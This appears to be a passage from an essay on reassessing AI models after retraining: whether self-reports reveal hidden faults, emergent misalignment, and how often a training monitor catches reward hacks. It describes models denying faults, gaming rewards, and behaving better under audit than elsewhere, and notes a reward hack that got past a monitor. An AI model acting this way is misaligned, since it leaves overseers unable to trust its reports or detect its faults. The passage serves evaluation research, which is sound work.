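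Neither result shows whether behavior changed too. Weckauff and colleagues tested this more directly by training models on 600 examples in which an AI claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models that had only the harmful training, but gave harmful answers about equally often. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that giving models a persona clearly changed the personality traits they reported, but did not consistently change what they did in behavioral tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for some traits, models that agreed more strongly with a statement about themselves were less likely to act accordingly.

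Training on self-descriptions sometimes changes conduct. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned to answer as a person talking to a counselor. After being told that an answer was wrong, models that had learned a negative belief about themselves were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to give up than those that had learned the positive counterpart. The belief also appeared in answers outside the counseling setting, at 44% to 88% of its original strength.

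Even training a model to describe itself accurately can change its behavior and make the description out of date. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict that behavior, but the training also changed it, so a prediction could fit the earlier version of the model better than the current one. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), some models trained to describe themselves behaved worse even when nobody asked them for a self-report.

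After retraining, evaluators have to remeasure how a model's answers relate to its conduct. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden fault. Before retraining, 80% of faulty models admit the fault and 1% of sound models falsely report one, so a denial lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to about 1%. If retraining teaches models to call themselves harmless, and only 10% of faulty models still admit the fault, a denial lowers the probability to only 4.6%. Evaluators who kept using the old figures would underestimate the risk by more than a factor of four.

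Assessors could measure again how well the model's answers reveal its faults by implanting known faults in copies of the retrained snapshot and asking those copies the same questions as before. A good result from the old snapshot can't replace this test, because retraining may have changed how the answers relate to the faults.

### When to assess a changed model again

Anthropic's update says that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", so its conclusions don't automatically extend to similar later models. The company says it is likely to repeat its analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change its overall assessment of risk. This is sensible, but Anthropic has to judge which runs are risky before it has fully assessed the results. Few people would have guessed that training on 800 wrong trivia answers could make a model broadly harmful. A rule that required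 a new assessment only after a large amount of training would also miss such cases.

Checking training data can help identify runs that need a closer look. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and that part detected all of them. It also detected about 90% of a set of reward hacks, tricks that earn a high score without properly doing the task. One hack it missed came with an inoculation prompt that described the trick as permitted. These results are weaker evidence that it would catch harmless-looking data whose effects nobody has discovered yet.

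Repeated assessments also need tests that the retraining hasn't spoiled. If a developer trains a model until it passes a test, the model may learn only to pass that test, much as a coached claimant can pass a memory test. Anthropic says it keeps its audits separate from its training data and doesn't train directly against them. But the audits influence which faults it tries to correct, so over many rounds a model could still come to behave better in the audits than elsewhere.

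Even a fresh assessment has limits. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested OpenAI's models while OpenAI tested Anthropic's. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) called the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature". They found no egregiously misaligned model, and took some reassurance from the time people had already spent using the models, a history that a newly retrained snapshot lacks.

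Fully reassessing every variant can take a lot of compute. Yoshida and colleagues tested 213 fine-tuned models published online on 1,523 safety prompts, so a single pass required more than 320,000 answers. They used the results to train adapters that help a model report whether its fine-tuning made it safer or riskier. The adapters also worked to some extent on models and kinds of risk not in their training data, so such reports could help developers decide which variants to test first.

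Self-reports would be a poor reason to skip testing the variants that report no problem. Suppose 20 of 200 variants have become harmful and self-reports reveal only half of them, as with the question about the two AI systems. A developer that fully tested only the variants that reported a problem would release the other 10 harmful ones. By testing a random sample of the variants that reported no problem, the developer could estimate roughly how many harmful ones the self-reports miss.

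Security agencies could leave years between reinvestigations because people usually change slowly, but they can't undo changes in an employee. A developer that keeps a copy of the model from before retraining can run the same tests on both versions and go back to the old one if the new one does worse.
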